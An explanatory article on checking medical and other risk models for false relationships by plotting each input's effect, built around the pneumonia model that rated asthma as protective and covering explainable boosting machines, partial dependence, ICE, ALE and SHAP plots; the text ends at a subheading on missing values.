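# Finding Faults in Risk Models by Plotting the Effect of Each Input

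## An accurate pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

A risk model estimates the chance of an outcome, such as death or a return to hospital, from recorded facts about a case. Developers usually test such a model by fitting it on part of their data and checking how well it predicts the rest. A model can pass that test and still contain a relationship that is false, or one that is true of the records but dangerous to act on. One way to look for such faults is to draw an effect plot for each input, which shows how the predicted risk changes as that input changes, and have someone who knows the field check for shapes that make no sense. Much of this work uses hospital data, and much of its motivation comes from a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s.

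The project, Cost-Effective Health Care, brought together pneumonia specialists and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University to identify patients who could safely recover at home on oral antibiotics. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites an average cost for inpatients 18 to 28 times that for outpatients. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal tool as one that needs only a few findings and calculations simple enough for a doctor to do on paper. The group still tried many kinds of model, including logistic regression (the standard statistical method in medicine), neural networks and programs that learn if-then rules.

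The neural networks were the most accurate models, as measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

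Those two numbers match the 2005 results of Cooper and colleagues, who trained on 1,601 patients, tested on 686, and predicted any "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for failing breathing or circulation. The gap probably overstates the network's advantage. The logistic regression had reached 0.829 with only 800 training cases and then got worse with more, which Cooper and colleagues tentatively attributed to how it selected variables. On the project's other, larger dataset, the network led by only about 0.02.

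Then the rule learner, a less accurate program, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for them. The team set the network aside because they reasoned that it had surely learned the same pattern from the same records, and that using it to decide admissions could send asthmatics home.

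The asthma fault alone would not have forced that decision. Caruana and colleagues list several ways the team could have repaired it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or dropping the asthma input. The team worried that the network had learned similar faults that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, may also get aggressive treatment and do better than average. A network could then rate pregnancy as protective, and nobody would know to check. The logistic regression had the asthma fault too, but as a negative weight that a person could see and change to zero or to a positive number.

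The story comes mainly from Rich Caruana, who trained the networks as a student on the project and published this account two decades later. Ambrosino and colleagues, writing at the time, list asthma among the inputs, but the rules they print concern patients under 23 with adequate blood oxygen (low risk) and patients with very low blood pressure (high risk). There is no good reason to doubt Caruana's account, since later models fitted to the same patients clearly show the asthma pattern.

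### The clinicians' explanation and the evidence for it

The researchers took the rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data and offered two reasons. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Once they arrive, hospitals treat them as high-risk, often admitting them straight to intensive care. On this account, the care was effective enough to bring their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

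Caruana and colleagues state the part of the explanation about intensive care as fact. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) writes instead that most patients with asthma "probably" went straight into hospital and "probably" pay more attention to their breathing. Neither account reports how many patients with and without asthma went into intensive care, or how long patients waited between first symptoms and treatment. The 46 inputs in the larger dataset could not supply these figures either, because they describe patients' history and condition around admission, not the care they received. So the explanation rests on clinical judgement, which the doctors formed after seeing the result they were explaining.

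Later studies of other patients give only patchy support to the special-care explanation. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (2014), Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues found that asthmatics arrived in a similar condition to other pneumonia patients and had similar outcomes. The 139 asthmatics among the 4,079 patients were also younger, with a mean age of 57 against 66 for the rest. Age alone could therefore produce a crude rule that asthma lowers risk, even without special care. Age is a weaker explanation for models that already include it as an input, as the later pneumonia models do.

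Influenza studies come closer to measuring the mechanism, though in a different disease. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* reports that, among patients in hospital with the 2009 pandemic strain, 50% of those with asthma and 39% of those without received antiviral drugs within two days of falling ill, which was not a significant difference. The difference was large among patients aged 10 to 17 (89% against 38%). Across all ages, steroid treatment did differ, with 61% of the asthmatics receiving it by mouth or vein, against 29% of the others. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* summarises a clinical study by Myles and colleagues, which found that asthmatics were more likely than others to have severe breathing trouble on admission, so milder illness does not explain their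 better outcomes. Myles and colleagues attributed those outcomes partly to steroids that the patients had taken before admission.

The effect plot for asthma would look the same whichever explanation is right, but the difference matters a good deal for the admission decision. If asthmatics survive because hospitals treat them aggressively, sending them home would deprive them of the treatment that saves them. If they survive because they already take steroids or seek help early, they would keep some of that protection at home.

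### Why held-out patients could not expose the fault

The larger dataset covers 14,199 adults with pneumonia discharged from 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, split them at random into 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. A random split is a good way to catch a model that has only memorised its training cases, but it can't catch the error about asthma, because the asthmatics in the test set came from the same hospitals and had the same kind of care as those in the training set.

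In a hypothetical example, 8% of asthmatics die under existing care and 25% would die if doctors sent them home. One model gives every asthmatic a risk of 8%, and another gives every asthmatic 25%. The first model scores better on test patients, with a mean squared error of 0.074 against 0.103. The second model also has a lower AUC, because it ranks asthmatics, most of whom survived, above some other patients who died. Collecting a million more records from the same hospitals would only make the first model's advantage more certain.

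It helps to write down what the records contain. Let x stand for what a doctor knows about the patient on arrival, and t for the care that follows. Then

P(death | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) · P(death | x, t)

A model fitted to the records estimates a patient's risk of death averaged over the kinds of care that hospitals gave similar patients, weighted by how often they gave each kind. Deciding whether to send a patient home requires knowing the risk of death with treatment at home. That risk has zero weight in the average, because all 14,199 patients in the dataset were inpatients.

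Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumed a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. If the doctors were right about asthma, this assumption fails for asthmatics. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data, but Cooper and colleagues rejected such a trial as unethical because it would send home some severely ill people who would have done better in hospital.

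The rule learner's results show how a rule set can look safe even if it mislabels patients with asthma. The clinicians wanted about 99% of the patients labeled "low risk" to survive. Ambrosino and colleagues met this target by making the program weigh a death among "low risk" patients 30 times as heavily as a needless "high risk" label. The resulting rules put 35% of the test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of those roughly 1,520 people died. But an asthmatic who lived because of a week in intensive care would count as a correct "low risk" label.

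The second dataset did include outpatients, but this only partly filled the gap. At one threshold, Cooper and colleagues' network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, 132 of whom had been treated in hospital. How those 132 would have fared at home is unknown, but the 2005 analysis assumes they would have fared the same as they did in hospital.

Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care wants to know who will die under the care people actually get. A model that rates asthmatics as lower-risk is better for that purpose, but it is wrong for admissions. Caruana gave a starker example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, a model can't learn from its records how risky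 it is to go without. Test accuracy doesn't measure that risk, however high it is. In the lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana imagines a model with a million patients, thousands of good inputs and an AUC of 0.95, and says it isn't safe to use unless a human expert can first understand and edit it.

### Log-odds and the additive model

To look for patterns like the asthma one, a reader needs a model that comes apart into pieces small enough to draw. The additive model does this. Its prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

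g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so its expected value, E[y], is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to the scale on which the model adds up the effects of the inputs. For risks, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a shape function, which takes the value of one input and returns the amount to add to the log-odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line.

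The graph of a shape function is that input's effect plot. The horizontal axis shows the input's value, such as age in years or asthma as no or yes, and the vertical axis shows the log-odds that the model adds for that value. Points above zero indicate a higher predicted risk, and points below zero a lower one. Caruana and colleagues shift each graph so that its average over the training patients is zero, and leave the overall death rate to the model's constant. Zero on the vertical axis therefore means no change from baseline, not zero risk.

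Log-odds take some getting used to, so an example may help. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to the same pneumonia database and found that a history of asthma cut the odds of death by 20%. Take a patient without asthma whose predicted risk is 10%:

- The odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, and the log-odds are ln(0.111) = −2.197.
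- Cutting the odds by 20% multiplies them by 0.8, which on the log scale means adding ln(0.8) = −0.22.
- The new total is −2.42, which converts back to a risk of about 8.2%.

The asthma graph drops by 0.22 between "no" and "yes", which lowers this patient's risk by just under two percentage points. The same drop would lower a sicker patient's risk from 50% to 44%. A given vertical distance on the plot always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the resulting change in probability depends on everything else about the patient. An increase of one point, roughly what the 2015 pneumonia model adds for a fever above 41.5°C, raises a 10% risk to about 23%.

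Small effects can also add up. Lengerich and colleagues report that a history of chest pain lowers the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, and chronic lung disease lowers them by 18%. For a patient with both of those and asthma, the predicted risk would fall from 10% to below 5%, even though doctors would consider all three bad signs. The drop may be smaller in practice, because asthma and chronic lung disease also add to the patient's disease count, which is a separate input with its own graph.

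### The same patients in 2015

Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients using an additive model, and built its shape functions from many small decision trees. They kept the original split into training and test patients. The data included 46 inputs for each patient, from age and medical history to blood tests and chest X-ray findings. Of the patients, 1,542 (10.86%) had died. One version of the model also included terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, and a reader can view each of these terms as a heat map.

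| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost (trees added one after another) | 0.8493 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 |

The AUCs in the table differ by less than 0.015, so they are weak evidence that the additive model is better than its rivals. They do show that, on these data, choosing a model people can read did not mean giving up accuracy. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression seems to come from the finer shapes it can fit. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had defined, such as ten bands for age. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

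The asthma pattern, which had turned up in the 1990s as one rule among hundreds, appeared again as the second graph in the figure. The graph showed predicted risk stepping down from "no" to "yes", and an editor could flatten that step or redraw it as a step up.

The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also sloped the wrong way, with each condition lowering the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, and say they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the 1990s team had no warning of these patterns, which Caruana believes the neural network had also learned. If the team had repaired the asthma fault and put the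 network into a clinical trial, those patterns would probably still have been in it.

The chest-pain graph may have a different explanation. Cooper and colleagues described the same 46 inputs in 1997, and the only chest-pain variable they listed was pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain when inhaling, which pneumonia itself can cause. If the 2015 paper's "history of chest pain" is that variable, the graph describes a symptom of the current illness, and the explanation that heart patients are watchful and already under a doctor's care does not obviously apply. People with pleuritic pain might go to hospital sooner, or tend to have a less deadly kind of pneumonia. The downward step on the graph fits any of these explanations.

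## Drawing the effect of each input

A developer can get an effect plot in two ways. The first is to fit a model made of curves that can be plotted, as Caruana and colleagues did with the pneumonia records in 2015. The plots then show the whole model, and adding up their heights gives every prediction exactly. The second is to take a finished black-box model, whose predictions do not split into such curves, and probe it by changing one input and recording how the prediction changes. Probing works on any model, including the neural network that the pneumonia team set aside, but every kind of probe leaves something out, and some show effects that apply to no real patient.

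### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the present-day form of the 2015 pneumonia model. "Boosting" means building a model from many small ones, each correcting some of the error left by those before it. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) describe the procedure in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, a study of where the ground slid sideways during the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The pneumonia data can illustrate it just as well.

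Fitting starts from the log-odds of the overall death rate. In the pneumonia data that rate is 10.86%, so the starting value is ln(0.1086/0.8914) = −2.105, and the model at first predicts the same 10.86% risk for every patient. The program then computes each patient's residual, which is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted risk. The residual is 0.891 for a patient who died and −0.109 for one who lived.

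Next, the program takes one input, say age, and fits a tiny decision tree to the residuals. A tree with three leaves cuts the age range in two places and assigns one number to each of the three groups. Suppose one group is everyone over 80, and 20% of them died (an invented figure). Their average residual is 0.20 − 0.1086 = 0.091. Boosting programs commonly divide this by p(1 − p), here 0.097, which gives a step of 0.94 on the log-odds scale. With a learning rate of 0.01, the program adds only a hundredth of that step, 0.0094, to the log-odds of patients over 80, which raises their predicted risk from 10.86% to about 10.95%.

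The program recomputes the residuals and fits a tree to them using the next input, repeating this until it has used every input. Then it starts another round with age. If age were the only input, the additions for patients over 80 would keep shrinking and their total would level off at 0.72, where the predicted risk reaches 20%. With 46 inputs, others such as kidney function explain part of the same deaths, so the age curve settles at different values.

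Hsiao and colleagues used the default settings of InterpretML, the software library that provides the EBM: a learning rate of 0.01, at most three leaves per tree and at most 5,000 rounds. Fitting stops early if 50 rounds in a row bring no improvement on a set of validation cases. For the pneumonia data, these settings would allow up to 230,000 trees. Nobody could read that many, but each tree uses only one input, so the program can add up all the trees for age into one curve:

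fⱼ(xⱼ) = Σₜ η · hⱼₜ(xⱼ)

Here hⱼₜ is the tree for input j in round t, and η is the learning rate. The sum is a table with one number for each range of ages, and the program no longer needs the trees.

The small steps matter because inputs overlap. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* that health records often contain height, weight and body mass index. A program that took a full step on weight would use up most of the residual that body mass index could have explained equally well, so whichever input came first would get the credit. With tiny steps and many turns, the order hardly matters and overlapping inputs share the credit. But one underlying cause can then be spread over several plots, each of which makes it look weak. Van Ness and colleagues, who had 1,590 inputs for 363,398 patients, ran a selection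 program to drop redundant inputs before fitting the EBM.

Once the single-input curves are finished, the program can add terms for pairs of inputs. It fits a quick two-input tree to the residuals for every pair, keeps the pairs that help most, and trains those in the same round-robin way. A further step, purification, moves any effect that one input can account for alone from the pair term to that input's curve. Otherwise, part of the effect of age could appear in the heat map for age and blood pressure, and the age plot would be wrong even though the predictions would be the same.

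The program also centres each curve at zero, as in the 2015 model. Without this, the heights would be arbitrary, because adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from the whole asthma curve would not change any prediction. The program adds the shifts to the constant, which then equals the average log-odds that the model predicts.

Hsiao and colleagues give an example of adding up the heights to get a prediction. The constant is 0, two inputs contribute −0.36 and +0.13, and their pair term contributes +0.25. The total is +0.02, which converts to a probability of 50.5%. (The paper prints the total as −0.02, a slip that also reverses the predicted class.)

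Finally, the program repeats the whole fit on several random samples of the training data, averages the resulting curves, and uses their spread to draw an uncertainty band. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) does something similar for an additive model built from neural networks. It splits the training data several times, trains a model on each split, and computes a confidence interval at every value of the input.

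A wide band means that the curve depends heavily on which cases happened to be in the sample. But a curve with a narrow band can still be misleading. The downward step for asthma would appear in nearly every refit because the pattern runs throughout the data, which is also why the random test split could not reveal the problem.

### Smooth curves and staircases

Trees can only cut a range into pieces and assign a number to each piece, so an EBM's curves are step functions. Traditional additive models instead use splines, which are short polynomial curves joined smoothly at points called knots.

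When a risk stays level up to some laboratory value and then jumps, a tree reproduces it exactly with a single cut. A smooth spline turns the jump into a slope and may overshoot on either side. When a risk rises by the same small amount with every year of age, a spline can draw it as a straight line, but trees need many small steps, and chance variation in the data makes some of them too high and others too low.

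For fault-finding, some untidiness in the curves is acceptable if they can show jumps, because a sudden change at one exact value is often what the reader is looking for. But Koike (2026), in *BAM*, fitted an EBM to the passenger list of the *Titanic* and found the curves for age and fare so irregular that their underlying trends were hard to make out. Koike's alternative allows only simple hills and valleys, each over a pair of inputs. These are quick to read, but they would also smooth over a sharp artefact. Van Ness, Block and Udell found that additive models made of ordinary neural networks also tend to smooth too much.

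Where data run out, a tree's prediction stays flat beyond the last cut, whereas a spline tends to continue in the same direction. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, fitted models to part of a car-insurance dataset, refitted them after adding the rest, and measured how far each curve had moved. On the dataset they analyse most closely, straight-line models moved least and splines most, with EBMs in between. In the claim-frequency model, by far the largest share of the splines' movement was in the curve for vehicle age, among the oldest cars, where there were few policies.

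### What the readable model costs in accuracy

If additive models were always as accurate as black-box ones, there would be little reason to plot a black box. The 2015 pneumonia comparison suggested that additive models can match black-box accuracy, and a much larger study supported this. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

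The competition has since become stronger. *TabArena*, a public benchmark, uses Elo ratings, as in chess, to rank models that predict from tables of data. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the full ranking as of October 2026. The table below shows some of the results for the 38 classification datasets. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each dataset was.

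| Model | Elo rating | Error of the best method, relative to this one |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 1,929 | 4% lower |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 19% lower |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,365 | 20% lower |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22% lower |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32% lower |

These are the versions that the benchmark tuned and combined into ensembles, except for LimiX-2, which ran with its default settings. The EBM is not far behind the boosted trees that were the usual black-box choice for this kind of data. The gap of 63 points implies that XGBoost would win on about 59% of datasets, and the error margins of the two ratings overlap. With default settings, the EBM was slightly ahead of XGBoost (1,245 against 1,225).

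LimiX-2, however, has a rating that implies it would beat the EBM on about 97% of datasets. It is a tabular foundation model, a new type of neural network that developers train in advance on many other tables. Its margin is also nontrivial. If error means 1 − AUC, cutting it by 22% would raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.88.

Average results over datasets are a poor guide to which model will be most accurate on a particular problem. When Côté and Côté modelled how often drivers make claims, the EBM was the most accurate model on one of three datasets, XGBoost was the most accurate on another, and a traditional insurance model matched XGBoost on the third. In the earthquake study, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.92 and the EBM 0.88.

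How much pair terms improve a model depends on how strongly its inputs interact. Koike ran the EBM with and without pair terms. On the *Titanic* data, adding them raised the AUC only from 0.857 to 0.865, but in predicting demand for rental bicycles, it cut the typical error in half, from 99.8 to 49.4.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises choosing a complex model only if its gain in accuracy is both significant and relevant, and leaves the practitioner to judge which gains are relevant. In hospital data, that judgement has to take into account that learning the asthma pattern raises a model's test accuracy. Still, a gain of 0.04 in AUC is large enough that many developers will want it, and some will have bought a model they can't replace, so both groups need plots of the model they have.

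### Partial dependence

The oldest widely used plot of this kind is the partial dependence plot. Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001, in the paper that also set out gradient boosting. Let f be the finished model, and split each case i into the input of interest and the rest of its record, rᵢ. The height of the plot at the value v is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

To compute one point on the curve, we set the chosen input to v in all n cases, keep the other inputs unchanged, run the model, and average the predictions. Repeating this for a series of values of v gives the curve. The method requires no knowledge of how the model works inside.

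King, Joachim and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty*, provide a good specimen. They trained XGBoost on 234,252 patients who had a hip or knee replaced, using 43 inputs from before the operation to predict death within a year. Overall, 0.574% of the patients died. The partial dependence plot for age contains these points:

| Age set to | Average predicted risk of death within a year |
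|---|---|
| 60 | 0.374% |
| 70 | 0.455% |
| 75 | 0.685% |
| 80 | 0.930% |
| 85 | 1.908% |

The curve rises slowly through the sixties and then steepens, and the risk doubles between ages 80 and 85. A surgeon would expect risk to increase with age. The median age was 66 and three quarters of the patients were 73 or younger, so the curve is less certain for patients in their eighties, because there were far fewer of them.

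The figure of 1.908% is the model's average prediction for all the patients after the software has changed their age to 85. Most of them keep the kidney function and blood count of someone in their sixties. Real 85-year-olds probably do worse on those measures, in which case the model's average prediction for them is higher than 1.908%.

In another panel of the same figure, predicted risk is highest, at 0.865%, when systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings) is 105, and lowest, at 0.422%, when it is 150. Readers should question this pattern, because doctors regard 150 as too high. Low pressure may be a sign of frailty or heart failure, or the pattern may come from how hospitals treat and record blood pressure. The plot can't show which explanation is right. King and colleagues also rank the inputs by importance, which is much more common in medical papers, but the ranking would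 not have revealed the pattern. Systolic pressure comes sixth, with a score of 0.142, which doesn't show whether predicted risk rises or falls as pressure increases.

The vertical axis in this study is probability, whereas an EBM's plots use log-odds. The choice affects the shape of the curve because, at risks as low as these, the same step in log-odds changes a sick patient's probability much more than a healthy one's. The average on a probability plot therefore reflects mostly what happens to the sickest patients. Clinicians find probabilities easier to read, but log-odds are better for comparing a black-box model with an additive one, or for checking whether an input has the same effect on everybody.

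### Opposite effects that cancel

An average can hide a great deal. Take a model with two inputs that predicts f = x₁·x₂, where x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x₂ is equally often −1 and +1 whatever the value of x₁. For half the cases, raising x₁ raises the prediction, and for the other half it lowers the prediction by the same amount. The partial dependence on x₁ is

PD(v) = ½ · (v · 1) + ½ · (v · (−1)) = 0

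for every v. The plot is a flat line, although x₁ matters to every single case. If x₁ were the dose of a drug, a reader would conclude that the model ignores the dose, when in fact it predicts that the drug helps half the patients and harms the other half.

The remedy is to skip the averaging. Goldstein and colleagues proposed this in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2015), under the name individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. For each case, the software draws

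ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

as a line of its own. For f = x₁·x₂, the result is a cross, with half the lines rising from left to right and half falling. The partial dependence curve is simply the average of all the lines, so it costs nothing to draw it on top of them.

With real data, the lines start at different heights because some patients are sicker than others, which makes differences in slope hard to see. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also suggest shifting all the lines so that they start from the same point. Drawing only a random sample of a few hundred lines also helps, since King and colleagues would otherwise have had 234,252.

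If the lines run parallel, the input has the same effect on everyone and the average is a fair summary. If they cross or fan out, the input interacts with another. The next step is to find that other input, for example by colouring the lines according to the value of a likely candidate.

Cancellation can also happen in models that aren't black boxes. An EBM that fits x₁·x₂ perfectly would have flat curves for both inputs, with the whole effect in the heat map for the pair, so someone who looked only at the single-input plots would miss it.

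### Averages over impossible cases

Partial dependence has a worse problem when inputs depend on each other. In the pneumonia data, for example, the disease count includes asthma. To draw the point for "asthma: yes", the software sets asthma to "yes" for every patient, including those with a disease count of zero, which is an impossible combination. Nothing in the training data constrained the model's predictions for these impossible patients, but those predictions get the same weight in the average as the others.

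A small example shows how much damage this can do. Let x₁ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let x₂ always equal x₁. The model predicts f = x₁, except that it adds 10 whenever x₁ is above 0.8 and x₂ is below 0.2. Since the two inputs are always equal, no case falls in that corner, and the model's prediction for every real case is just x₁. But to compute the partial dependence at 0.9, the software sets x₁ to 0.9 in all cases and leaves x₂ as it was. In a fifth of them, x₂ is below 0.2, so

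PD(0.9) = 0.9 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.9

The model predicts 0.9 for every real case with x₁ = 0.9. Yet the plot rises gently until x₁ = 0.8 and then jumps by 2, which looks like the kind of threshold a reader is trying to find. ICE curves at least hint at the problem, because a fifth of them jump by 10 and the rest don't jump.

Averaging only over real cases near each value avoids the impossible records but mixes the effects of related inputs. Suppose a model uses kidney function and ignores age. Older patients have worse kidney function on average, so the average predicted risk would be higher for 80-year-olds than for 60-year-olds, and the plot would show an age effect that the model does not have.

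Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu found a way round both problems, which they published in 2020 as the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. It has four steps:

1. Divide the range of the input into K intervals with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K, usually so that each holds about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in interval k, compute the prediction twice, with the input at the upper edge and at the lower edge, and take the difference.
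3. Average these differences over the nₖ cases in the interval: Δₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)].
4. Add up the averages from left to right, so that the height at edge z_m is Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_m, and shift the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

The software moves each case only to the edges of its own interval, so the altered records stay close to real ones. Each case's other inputs are the same in both predictions, so taking the difference removes their influence. In the kidney example, changing a patient's age from 79 to 81 would not change the prediction, so the ALE plot for age would correctly be flat.

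In the example with the hidden corner, we can divide the input's range into ten intervals of width 0.1. The cases between 0.8 and 0.9 all have x₂ in that same range, far from the corner, and their predictions rise by 0.1 from the lower edge of the interval to the upper edge. The cases in every other interval are also far from the corner, and their predictions rise by the same amount, so the ALE plot is a straight line with a slope of 1 and no jump.

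The protection depends on narrow intervals. With a single interval from 0 to 1, the software would move cases with x₂ below 0.2 to x₁ = 1, into the corner, and the total rise would be 3 instead of 1. But very narrow intervals contain few cases, which makes the curve noisy.

ALE has other limits. It is still an average, so the effects in f = x₁·x₂ cancel exactly as they do in partial dependence. Each stretch of the curve comes from different cases, so the rise from age 60 to 85 is a sum of small changes measured on successively older patients. When inputs are strongly related, that sum does not show how one patient's prediction would change over those 25 years. ALE also does not suit an input with unordered categories, such as the hospital a patient went to, unless someone first puts the categories in a sensible order.

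The partial dependence plot that went wrong can still be useful. The model does add 10 in that corner, and real cases may start to fall there if hospitals change how they record one of the inputs. ALE describes how the model behaves on cases like those in the data, while partial dependence can expose odd behaviour outside the data, provided the reader knows that the jump may be a sign of it.

### SHAP dependence plots

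The remaining plot starts from individual predictions. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the inputs in a set S have the values of the case in question and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. With p inputs, the share of input j is

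φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. In words, reveal the inputs one at a time in some order, note how much the average prediction changes when input j appears, and average that change over all possible orders. The shares of all the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction.

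The joint-replacement model has 43 inputs, so there are about 4.4 trillion sets to consider for each input. King and colleagues ran TreeExplainer, a faster method that uses the structure of decision trees, on a random sample of 5,000 patients.

A SHAP dependence plot has one point for each case, with the value of the input on the horizontal axis and the input's share of the prediction on the vertical axis. For a purely additive model, with SHAP applied on the log-odds scale, the points fall exactly on the centred shape function, but they scatter if the model has interactions. In Koike's plots of an XGBoost model of the *Titanic* data, passengers with the same value of an input had quite different shares, so the points formed vertical bands instead of a curve. Koike objects that such a plot does not identify the other inputs that cause the scatter. This is true of the basic plot, but colouring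 the points by a second input often helps if the reader guesses the right one.

For f = x₁·x₂, the share of x₁ is x₁·x₂/2. The plot is a cross, like the ICE plot, but its lines are half as steep because the rule assigns the other half of the interaction to x₂. A reader who took the slope for the full effect of x₁ would underestimate its size by half.

SHAP also has the problem of impossible cases. To compute v(S), the software fills in the inputs outside S, usually with values from other cases in the data. This produces the same kind of impossible record as partial dependence does. In the corner example, a real case with x₁ = x₂ = 0.9 has a prediction 0.4 above average. SHAP gives x₁ a share of +1.4 and x₂ a share of −1.0. These shares add up to the right total, but both reflect the model's predictions in a corner far from this case. The table gives the plot for x₁ in each example.

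| Plot for x₁ | f = x₁·x₂ | Hidden corner |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Flat | Jumps by 2 at 0.8 |
| ICE curves | Half rise, half fall | A fifth of the curves jump by 10 at 0.8 |
| ALE | Flat | Straight line, no jump |
| SHAP dependence | Two crossing lines at half the slope | Jumps by 1 at 0.2 and again at 0.8 |

Despite these flaws, plots of finished models do reveal real faults. Hsiao and colleagues describe an earlier XGBoost model for earthquakes in which stronger shaking lowered the predicted chance that the ground would slide, which is physically backwards. They object that after-the-fact explanations, which can reveal such errors, offer no way to correct them, whereas a curve in an EBM can be edited.

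### Choosing a plot and drawing the data beneath it

A developer who is free to choose should start with an EBM, even if a black-box model will make the final predictions. Many faults come from the records, and any accurate model is likely to learn them. Côté and Côté found that an EBM's curves for vehicle age and latitude followed the same trends as the partial dependence plots of an XGBoost model fitted to the same policies. Checking the EBM isn't enough to clear the black box, though, because the black box may have faults in interactions that the EBM left out.

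For the black-box model itself, partial dependence with a sample of ICE curves on the same axes is a good default when the input is only weakly related to the others. When the input is closely related to others, as age is to most medical measurements, ALE is the safer choice. Producing both plots takes little computation, and if they differ, the reader should find out which altered records cause the difference before trusting either. SHAP dependence plots are most useful for tracing a strange pattern back to actual cases, since each point represents one case.

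Each of these plots should also show where the data lie. King and colleagues put a rug plot under each curve, a row of small marks that shows the observed values. Côté and Côté draw the density of the data above their curves and shade the sparse regions. In the earthquake study, the EBM lowered the predicted risk where groundwater lay less than 0.7 metres below the surface, although shallow groundwater makes the soil more likely to slide. The curve alone doesn't show that only 21 sites in the training data had groundwater that shallow, and that the ground had slid at 2 of them.

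For rare outcomes, it helps to mark the deaths on the plot as well as the patients. At a death rate of 0.574%, a stretch of the curve based on 1,000 patients includes about six deaths, and two more or fewer would visibly bend it. All of this assumes that the developer isn't hiding anything, because developers can manipulate after-the-fact explanations. Côté and Côté count this weakness against black-box models in insurance pricing.

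## Spotting missing values and values filled in by software

Hospital records often have many missing values, for example because a doctor skips a test that looks unnecessary or a nurse writes down only the readings that are out of range. Most modelling programs need a number in every cell, so someone fills the blanks before fitting the model, either with a code such as 0 or −1 or with a guess (imputation). A code appears on an effect plot as a lone point at a value no patient could have, sometimes with a gap where the missing readings should be. A guess can appear as a narrow spike at the input's average.

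### A normal pulse recorded as zero

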